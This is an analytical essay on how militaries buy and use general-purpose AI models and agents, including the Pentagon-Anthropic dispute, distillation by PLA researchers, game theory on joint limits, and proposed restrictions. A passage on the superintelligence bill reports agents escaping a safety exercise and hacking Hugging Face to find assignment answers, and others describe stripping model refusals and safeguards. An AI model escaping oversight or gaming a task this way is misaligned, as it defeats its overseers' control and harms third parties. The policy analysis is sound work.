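A military that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids nearly all the limits that American developers argued about with the Pentagon. A license may forbid military use, but the developer cannot enforce it without seeing who uses the model, and it cannot switch off or change a copy on somebody else's computer. The user can also train away the model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House committee on China, estimated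 that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that China's People's Liberation Army and defense industry had adapted foreign language models, including Meta's Llama, for intelligence work, even though Llama's license bans military use.

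A tender that names DeepSeek is poor evidence of whether DeepSeek wants its models used by a military. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools built on its models. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware supplier. The American companies Airbnb and DoorDash have used Chinese models in a similar way, and both told the House investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

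Some Chinese developers may be helping the country's military willingly. A US State Department spokesman told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

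A military that downloads a model still needs chips, and it needs more of them for larger models and more users. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for research with fairly small DeepSeek and Qwen models. Militaries also depend on developers to keep publishing new versions. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would be a problem for another country's military if it relied on them, but presumably not for the PLA.

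### Learning from closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, but outsiders can use distillation to copy some of the models' abilities. Researchers send a model thousands of questions and train a smaller model of their own on its answers. They can then run the smaller model on a closed network. Distillation is common in the industry and often legitimate, but developers dispute its use without their permission.

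AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that monitors social media.

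These cases show that refusing to sell a model to a country does not stop its military researchers from benefiting from it. They are weaker evidence of demand for general agents, because distillation often turns a general model into a narrow tool. A program that sorts social media posts cannot do most of what Claude can. Some of the papers describe work that did not start from a general model, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone.

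Sunny Cheung, who wrote the Jamestown study with Lau and analyzed more than 60 of the papers, told Reuters that the researchers were also trying to capture the models' reasoning steps. If they succeed, their smaller models could handle a wider range of work. Anthropic warned that such copies may lose the original's safeguards.

### France, NATO and Britain

France has made the clearest purchase of general-purpose models outside the United States. Its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI developer, on January 8, 2026. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the armed forces, the ministry's own departments and several affiliated bodies, including the atomic energy commission and the navy's hydrographic service, which makes sea charts. These users do such different work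 that they are unlikely to need the same narrow program.

The three-year contract includes models, AI assistants and tools for working through documents, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. These products are closer to GenAI.mil than to the Pentagon's planned agents for helping direct battles. Mistral will also adapt its models with defense data and build applications for particular operational needs, according to Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*.

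France buys AI for weapons separately from general-purpose AI. In December 2025, its procurement agency gave Airbus a contract worth up to €50 million to put AI components into the armed forces' weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems (Airbus, 2025). Like the Pentagon, the French defense ministry seems to want both kinds of AI.

Mistral's models will run on France's infrastructure, which the company said would ensure "full control over critical data and technologies", according to Marchandon's report for Reuters. Mistral could still write limits on use into the contract, but it would have trouble detecting violations on computers that the customer runs. It also has less reason than a foreign supplier to insist on limits, since part of its appeal to the ministry is that it is French.

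In April 2025, NATO's communications agency announced that it had acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for the command that runs the alliance's operations. The agency listed large language models among the system's tools and said the purchase had taken only six months. NATO therefore has general-purpose models in a system for planning and targeting, as the United States does, but the announcement doesn't show how much officers use them. Britain's defense ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that September to speed up decisions, planning and targeting. This is weaker evidence that a military bought general-purpose models, because software for those tasks can also rely on narrow ones.

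### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented case of a supplier enforcing a limit on a foreign military involves Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times as high in March 2024 as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. These are narrow uses of widely available technology. Buying it through a cloud account took no special agreement with OpenAI, which said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

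In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft opened a review. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith cited Microsoft's rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

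Microsoft could turn off the services because they ran on its own computers. If the unit had downloaded an open model and kept the recordings on its own servers, Microsoft would have had nothing to turn off. Even so, the company acted only after journalists had described the project. Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's business records and, for privacy reasons, had not looked at the customer's data. A supplier that protects its customers' privacy in this way will often learn what they are doing only after others do.

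The cut-off's effect was also limited. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands in early August and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, much as Anthropic's refusal ended its part in the Pentagon's work, but another supplier was apparently available in both cases.

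### The reasons buyers give

China and the United States each cite the other as a competitor in military AI. Many Chinese strategists think AI could let the PLA narrow the gap with the American military or overtake it, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read targeted particular American strengths, such as submarines and satellites. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree" but that it was determined to catch up.

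A Pentagon report from December 2025, described by DefenseScoop (2025), listed coding for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda as military uses for language models. It warned that links between Chinese companies and the armed forces gave the PLA a chance to adopt the latest commercial advances. The House committees cited the PLA's tenders in arguing for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work.

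In May 2024, the French ministry created the agency that oversees the Mistral agreement. Its stated aim was for France to master AI without relying on other nations, which would include allies. China has a similar motive, which Chinese writers call "algorithmic sovereignty". Governments with this concern want a model that no foreign company or state can withdraw, and the Anthropic dispute and Microsoft's cut-off will have strengthened that preference.

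The PLA also has a motive that doesn't depend on rivals or suppliers and would remain even if the United States stopped buying AI. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

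## Arguments about whether military buying makes agents harder to restrict

The US military and the PLA both want general-purpose models, but this doesn't show that their buying makes agents harder to restrict, because a military might oppose limits even if it owned no AI. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, publicly rejected a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Sherman said that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and answered "No". He said this two years before the first contract for agents, so the contracts cannot have caused the opposition and matter only if they add to it.

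### Dependence on agents already in use

Suppose an intelligence office builds an agent that sorts ten thousand reports a night. Within a year, the office has reassigned its clerks, new analysts have never learned to sort reports by hand, and three other offices plan their mornings around the agent's summaries. A ban would disrupt work at all four offices on the first day, while its benefits would be spread across the world and might take years to appear. Commanders who once had no opinion about agents would have a reason to oppose restrictions on them.

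The closest thing to a test of this argument is the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's systems. A Reuters story in Air Force Times (March 2026) described staff who had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers who stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it had been a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders to find themselves "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", according to Fortune.

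Yet the Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months, despite a war. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's CSET, told the magazine that the military was using Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. If she is right, the military had less to lose than Michael's alarm suggests.

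But the Pentagon replaced one general model with others, so the episode shows how much it depended on Anthropic, not how much it depends on general models. People who were reluctant to switch to Grok would presumably object more to giving up general models permanently and using Excel instead. The department also responded to the episode by adding suppliers, going from one frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Having more suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one company, but it also makes general models as a whole harder to give up.

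The military still doesn't seem to depend much on agents in particular. In April, GenAI.mil had about one agent session a week for every seven users. The argument from dependence also applies only to rules that would take away something already in use. A limit on agents more capable than today's wouldn't disrupt any existing workflow, so dependence is mostly a reason to set limits early.

### Rivalry between states

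A state that gives up agents alone is weaker against one that keeps them, so each waits for the other. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made this point in September 2026 in response to calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported. The PLA's tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen give this argument some support. But it is an argument against stopping alone, and it doesn't settle whether the United States should stop if China did too.

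The difference is clearer in a simple game where two states, A and B, each choose whether to limit their agents or keep them. If both limit them, each scores 0. An agent that escapes its owner's control could damage both countries, so each state loses 4 points from this danger if one of them keeps agents and 6 if both do. The second state's agents add less danger because a single runaway agent could do much of the harm. If only one state keeps agents, it also gains a military advantage, and the other loses the same amount. If both keep them, the advantages cancel out.

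The table gives A's score for two sizes of advantage. B's position is the mirror image.

| What the states do | A's score if the advantage is worth 3 | A's score if the advantage is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 0 | 0 |
| A keeps, B limits | −1 | 1 |
| A limits, B keeps | −7 | −9 |
| Both keep | −6 | −6 |

In both columns, both states prefer a joint limit to a race, because 0 is better than −6, but whether the limit would last depends on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 3, A does best by copying B. If B limits, A scores 0 by limiting and −1 by keeping its agents. If B keeps its agents, A scores −7 by limiting and −6 by keeping. A joint limit is therefore stable once each side expects the other to honor it. With an advantage of 5, each state does better by keeping its agents whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states end up at −6 although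 both would prefer 0.

Doubts about checking can also ruin the stable case. Suppose the advantage is 3 and A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is secretly keeping its agents. A's expected payoff is −7*p* if it limits and −1 × (1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −1 − 5*p*, if it keeps. Limiting is better only while *p* is below one half. For an advantage of *g*, the threshold for *p* is (4 − *g*)/2, so it falls to 25% at an advantage of 3.5 and to 5% at 3.9. A fairly small rise in the military value of agents can thus mean that limiting requires far more trust.

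Inspection can remove the incentive to cheat in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *q* before it gains anything, and that the other state then goes back to keeping agents. With an advantage of 5, a state that cheats scores 1 if it isn't caught and −6 if it is, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once *q* is above one in seven. With an advantage of 10, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than half the time.

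Some states would also refuse even a perfectly enforced limit. A state whose leaders think the danger is close to zero would refuse because they see nothing to gain from the bargain. A state that expects to win the race would refuse too. If A's agents were so much better than B's that a race gave A a lead worth 7, A would score 1 when both states kept their agents, and it would reject the joint limit that B badly wanted.

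The real payoffs are unknown, but officials speak as if the military gain were very large. According to AFCEA, a defense communications association, Stanley said the Army teaches that one headquarters cell can execute 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas US forces in Iran "were executing more than 1,000 a day". Stanley's own total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. One cell is also a poor comparison for an entire air campaign, and some of the gain came from vision models that a restriction on agents would not affect. But governments act on how large they believe the advantage is. In his January strategy, Hegseth judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of imperfect alignment. That judgment puts the United States in the game's right-hand column or beyond it.

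The rivalry argument supports a joint limit with good inspection, and Stanley's wording is compatible with one, but nobody has built the inspection. A blog post quoted by ABC News (2026) argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. It warned that AI can be "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Military buying can make a joint limit less stable even if the agents turn out to be of little use, because each tender or contract that the other side reads about raises its estimate of *p*.

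### Lobbying and the size of defense revenue

If the Pentagon comes to value the agents a company sells it, military leaders may join the company in opposing a legislature's attempts to restrict them. Toh and Ayoub make the best case for this. They report that industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. One of their examples is Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, who warned that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China and blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy.

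Military sales are not a noticeable share of revenue for most frontier developers with published figures, which weakens the argument that money from these sales makes agents harder to restrict.

| Company and type of sales | Government sales | Total sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing and expected Defense Department contracts (March 2026) | More than $150 million a year | About $19 billion a year | 0.8% |
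| Anthropic, all public-sector customers (expected for 2026) | More than $500 million a year | About $19 billion a year | 2.6% |
| OpenAI, full ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement | $200 million in all | About $10 billion a year | 2% |
| SpaceX with xAI, all US agencies (2025) | About $3.7 billion a year | $18.7 billion a year | 20% |

Anthropic's government figures come from its executives' sworn court statements, as summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The total is the annual rate given in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. Anthropic soon outgrew that rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $150 million would be about 0.2% of a year's sales.

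SpaceX is the exception, but it earns much of its government money from rockets. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US program for national-security launches, as well as NASA's cargo and crew flights to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). With that much launch business, SpaceX would have good reason to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon over an AI contract, which may help explain why xAI accepted the any-lawful-use standard early. Avoiding a dispute to protect launch contracts is different from lobbying to protect sales of agents.

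A developer that earns one percent of its revenue from defense is unlikely to fight a law to protect that revenue, but it has a much bigger reason to protect its core business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that AI that helps build better AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A ceiling on capable agents would threaten that plan even if the Pentagon had never bought a model.

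Revenue may be a poor measure of a military customer's political value, though. A company that complains to Congress about lost sales gets less sympathy than one that says, with a general's support, that a bill will take a tool away from soldiers. The sales could also grow. Anthropic's annualized sales to public-sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company had projected several billion dollars within five years. Contractors such as Palantir and Anduril already depend on defense money and sell products that contain general-purpose models, so they have the financial motive that the developers mostly lack. But Sankar's complaint was about regulation in general, which makes it weak evidence of a campaign against limits on agents.

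### Secrecy

A limit on what agents may do is less useful if compliance is hard to check. To check a rule that an agent must stop for human approval after an hour, an inspector would need the agent's logs. The developer might be able to provide them on an ordinary commercial service, but it often can't on the Pentagon's networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the military used Claude, and a foreign inspector would have even less information. Harper reported that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which have still tighter controls. A government that kept its promise would therefore have trouble proving it, which raises *p* on the other side even when nobody is cheating.

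One answer is to monitor the training of models rather than their military use. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center, a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of chips. Satellites can detect the building, and suppliers can count the chips. If an agreement limits what anyone may train, inspectors have less need to read a headquarters' logs in wartime.

This works only while civilian companies do the training, but under the AI Arsenal plan the Pentagon would train general models in its own data centers. Seeing such a data center from above would not tell an inspector what was being trained inside. Users can also make an agent more capable after training, even on a closed network, by giving it more tools or letting it run for longer. Secrecy is therefore a serious problem for rules about how militaries use agents and a smaller one for rules about training, at least until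 militaries train their own.

### Pressure on suppliers

Developers could restrict agents themselves by refusing to supply them for certain purposes, but this fails if the military can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to waive their normal user restrictions for the Pentagon. The department then threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official promised that the company would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

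The dispute did cost Anthropic some business. Its commercial chief told the court that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that one partner had replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended more than $100 million in expected sales. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI plan, called the Pentagon's action "attempted corporate murder".

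If the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to hurt its business, the attempt failed. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from about $19 billion around the time of the dispute to more than $30 billion, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. Most customers evidently cared more about the product than about the Pentagon's opinion of it. A rival might conclude that it too could hold to a principle without losing business.

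The rival would have to be very successful, because a weaker developer would lack two protections that Anthropic had. Anthropic could absorb the loss because its sales were growing so fast. It also had some leverage because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work, as one official conceded to Axios.

All of this counts against relying on company policies, but if anything it strengthens the case for legislation, because the buyer can't avoid a law that binds every supplier by switching to another one. The harm to legislation is more indirect, since developers who have seen what happened to Anthropic may be slower to tell Congress that their own products need limits.

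### Could military buyers make agents safer?

A counterargument is that military buying could make agents easier to restrict, because militaries are natural customers for controllable AI and their money would pay for it. An officer needs a system that does what it is told and nothing else, since an agent that strays from its task endangers its own side first.

Some of the Trump administration's statements support keeping AI controllable. One of the four pillars of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, is assurance, meaning AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward caution. Michael also said that month that AI companies had a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation, according to Stassis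 (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Kane and Chaudhry also argue for testing on practical grounds, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has identified.

The Pentagon wants controllable AI but has not fully staffed or funded the work of checking whether its AI is controllable. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum gave no office responsibility for assurance and directed no money to it, while requiring new models within about a month of release. A new board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the office overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Air University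 reported that Hegseth has promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

Controlling an agent is also different from limiting its capability. An agent that follows every order perfectly could still far exceed a treaty's capability limit, and a commander might prefer it for that reason. Military demand for obedience could help produce safety standards, but it gives much less support to limits on capability, and it can work against safeguards that require the agent to refuse.

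The Pentagon has the bargaining power to demand safety measures through its contracts. Hegseth ordered a single clause into every contract for AI services, and suppliers accepted it. He could have ordered tests, logs and a working off switch in the same way, but the clause he chose removed the developers' limits. The published parts of the 2025 agreements call for developers to forecast risks but don't require them to pass any test.

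A better point is that the military market is small. When defense makes up around one percent of a developer's sales, it is hard to argue that the industry needs military money or would collapse under a rule that cut it off. But the Pentagon has more power than other customers of that size, because it belongs to a government that can threaten to compel supply, keep a company out of other firms' defense work and veto legislation.

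The most hopeful evidence is that armed forces have given up weapons they already owned, so buying agents does not by itself make limits impossible. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles that both had deployed. They destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its members to destroy their stockpiles, and its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites.

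Under the missile treaty, inspectors could count missiles, and both sides kept other missiles that could hit the same targets. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years in spite of it. Software is closer to biological weapons than to missiles in how easily a state can hide it. However, the availability of substitutes might carry over from the missile treaty. If bounded services can do most of what general agents do, as Drexler holds, militaries could use those services instead, and the advantage *g* in the game would be small.

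### Exemption and obstruction

People who worry about military buyers often conflate the claim that militaries will want an exemption from any restriction on agents with the claim that militaries will prevent such restrictions altogether.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon would want an exemption from restrictions on agents. It spent months fighting two limits on its own use of Claude and let talks break down publicly rather than accept them. It did not object to the much stricter rules that Anthropic applies to everybody else. This suggests that it wants freedom for itself and may not care what a bank or a hospital can do with an agent. Governments have long exempted militaries from rules that bind civilians. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, does not apply to military aircraft, and airlines have had international safety rules ever since.

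The evidence for obstruction is weaker. It consists mainly of Sherman's "No" in 2023 and Stanley's remark in 2026, and both were rejecting a pause or slowdown in AI development, not discussing rules for civilian agents.

For general-purpose models, though, the Pentagon can go from requesting an exemption to obstructing a rule, because it buys the same models as the public. In May it received Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of its release. An exemption would spare the military from a rule that agents must get approval before they spend a customer's money. But if a rule stopped Google from building its next model, the military would lose that model too. An exemption would then help only if somebody built a model for the armed forces alone, without hundreds of millions of other users to share the cost. The Pentagon would have to pay for that model or take the cheaper option of opposing the rule.

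Exempting the armed forces also has a drawback. If both states in the game do so, each has to assume that the other's military is keeping its agents, whatever civilian companies have agreed to give up.

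## Which restrictions on agents would collide with military use

A military needs an exemption only from a rule that would stop something it does or plans to do. "Restricting agents" can mean banning agents that run without human control, banning superintelligence, replacing agents with bounded services, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Some of these rules would forbid known military uses, and others would barely affect them.

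### Four kinds of restriction

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the bottom, the model processes text and has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, it chooses which tools to call and, higher still, whether to take another step. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code without keeping to limits people set beforehand. Mitchell and her colleagues, then all at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody should build such agents because the risks to people grow as users give up control. They view agents more favorably when people keep some control.

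In one of their examples, from 1980, US military warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error.

Their definition fits military systems poorly. A planning agent that writes and runs a ten-line program to add up fuel could count as fully autonomous if nobody has limited what code it may write. A drone that fires at whatever its vision software recognizes would rank as much less autonomous because it writes no code.

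Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Under their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to have such abilities. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

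The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The summary contains no military exemption, and the ban applies to every "person or entity". It is legally unclear whether that includes the Pentagon. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, but "entity" might include it. Even if the ban did not cover the Pentagon, it would cover the Pentagon's suppliers, so the Pentagon would have to build any superintelligent model itself.

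One line in the summary is more favorable to armed forces. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", and a cyberattack that a military commander has lawfully ordered is presumably authorized. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter than the summary on systems that can subvert shutdown commands. It includes them in the ban itself, whereas under the summary the agency would remove that ability.

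Casar has since favored a narrower restriction, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that he called such a ban a priority for the next Congress. It would leave the military every model it already has and would affect the Pentagon mainly by slowing the arrival of new ones.

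Eric Drexler's bounded services were a forecast and a design that someone would still have to turn into a rule. In his report, some services would propose plans for large decisions, others would look for flaws, and people would choose. AI research could speed up in a similar way, with many specialized tools each automating part of the work and no single agent rewriting itself. Drexler expected competition between states to push tactical decisions such as missile guidance toward direct AI control, because speed matters so much there. Strategic decisions usually leave time for review, so leaders would gain little by handing them over.

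Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would not act at all (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system could also check agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the chance was too high.

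Intelligence staff could ask a non-agentic model, such as a Scientist AI, where a missile launcher was probably hidden, and nothing would happen until somebody acted on the answer. But a programmer could build an agent by connecting the model to a second program that acts on each answer and then sends the next question. A rule that required non-agentic AI would therefore have to cover the software around a model as well as the model.

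Both laws and company policies include rules that require human approval. Such a rule lists actions that an AI system may not take until a person agrees. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. OpenAI's policy has a looser version, which bans automating high-stakes actions without human review.

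Military powers have accepted this principle for one action. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections or penalties, and neither country gave up anything it was known to want. Still, the agreement suggests that rival militaries would accept a short list of actions more easily than a limit on agents in general.

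### Five military uses under the four rules

The table applies each rule as if it had no military exemption. "Depends" marks an answer that turns on a definition.

| Military use | Ban on fully autonomous agents | Ban on superintelligence | Bounded services only | Human approval for listed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-filling agent | Allowed | Depends: do today's general models "match" people? | Already a service | Outside the rule, unless the list includes submitting the form |
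| Team of cyber-defense agents | Depends: do its commands count as new code, and are its limits firm? | Depends, as above | Can be rebuilt; little delay for prepared responses, a long one for unfamiliar attacks | Allowed with a check before each listed action, at a cost of minutes |
| Planning agent | Depends: may it write and run its own code? | Depends, as above | Can be rebuilt as linked services, at a cost of minutes to hours | Outside the rule until someone issues orders |
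| Target identification | Outside the rule | Vision models outside it; for a language model, depends as above | Mostly a service already | Identifying is outside the rule; for the strike, depends: what counts as approval? |
| Drone swarm | Mostly outside the rule | Outside it, apart from any general model used to command the swarm | Allowed if the mission has limits of area and time | Depends: can one approval cover many targets? |

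Whether the superintelligence ban would collide with military use depends almost entirely on the word "match". The leading general models already match skilled people at many kinds of office work, programming and analysis. If the new agency decided that this range was broad enough, the ban would remove Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok from GenAI.mil, along with the clerk's form-filling agent. If the agency decided that a system had to match people at nearly all mental tasks, the ban might affect no current military use. A Pentagon lawyer would have to oppose the first reading but could accept the second, at least until the models improved.

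The pause in the same bill is easier to interpret. It would leave existing models in place but stop the supply of better ones, which would affect every use that relies on general models, including harmless uses.

Cyber defense is the use that most of these rules would significantly change. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to find an intruder and repair the damage, at 15 seconds a step. Alone, it finishes in ten minutes. If a person has to approve every step and takes a minute each time, the job takes 50 minutes, and the intruder may have moved on to other machines. If the list of actions that need approval includes only the four steps that change something on the network, such as deleting a file or closing an account, the job takes 14 minutes. The length of the list could therefore determine whether the approval rule is tolerable or makes the agent too slow to stop the intruder.

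The timing of approval also matters. The Army's agents currently finish a task before an operator checks the work, which would satisfy a rule requiring review but not one requiring permission before the agent acts.

A cyber-defense team limited to bounded services could still respond quickly to attacks it had prepared for, because a service can act by itself within its bounds. For example, a service might cut an infected computer off from the network for ten minutes and call an analyst, as fast as any agent could. The team would be slower against attacks that nobody had prepared a service for, because a person would have to work out which services to use and in what order. An independent agent would be most valuable against those same attacks, so the Army would probably resist a rule requiring bounded services even if they handled 95% of incidents without delay.

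Planning is much easier to rebuild from separate software services. A staff that now takes weeks to write a campaign plan would lose little if different services drafted the options, simulated them and checked for mistakes, with an officer reviewing the results at each stage. The Air Force has already linked three planning tools from different companies in a trial. A headquarters would lose more during a fast battle, when the plan changes every few minutes and each review takes up a good part of the time between changes.

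Requiring a person to approve every strike might take less staff time than talk of machine speed suggests. Reviewing 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 officers. At half an hour each, it would take 500 hours, or one shift for 63 officers, which is still a small fraction of the targeting cell of the Iraq war. The military would, however, lose the chance to hit targets that move away during the review. If a click after ten seconds counted as approval, it would lose no targets this way, but the rule would protect very few people.

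The approval problem is harder for drone swarms, because an enemy can jam the radio link a drone needs to request permission. A drone that needed approval for each target would then have to hold fire, yet many buyers want autonomous drones precisely for when the link is jammed. The conflict mostly disappears if one approval can cover a group of targets, such as every tank in a valley until noon. The Pentagon's weapons directive already lets an operator select targets as a group.

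The other three rules barely affect the swarm. Restrictions aimed at general-purpose agents are poorly suited to narrow weapons, and a government could agree to most of them without taking any drones out of service. This makes them easier for a military to accept, but it also means they would do little to limit autonomous killing.

### How current agreements treat armed forces

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits each company to four layers of safeguards. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. These duties apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the published passages do not mention military customers.

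The Accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that it makes industry self-regulation the federal government's response to a series of AI safety failures. Basu also reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

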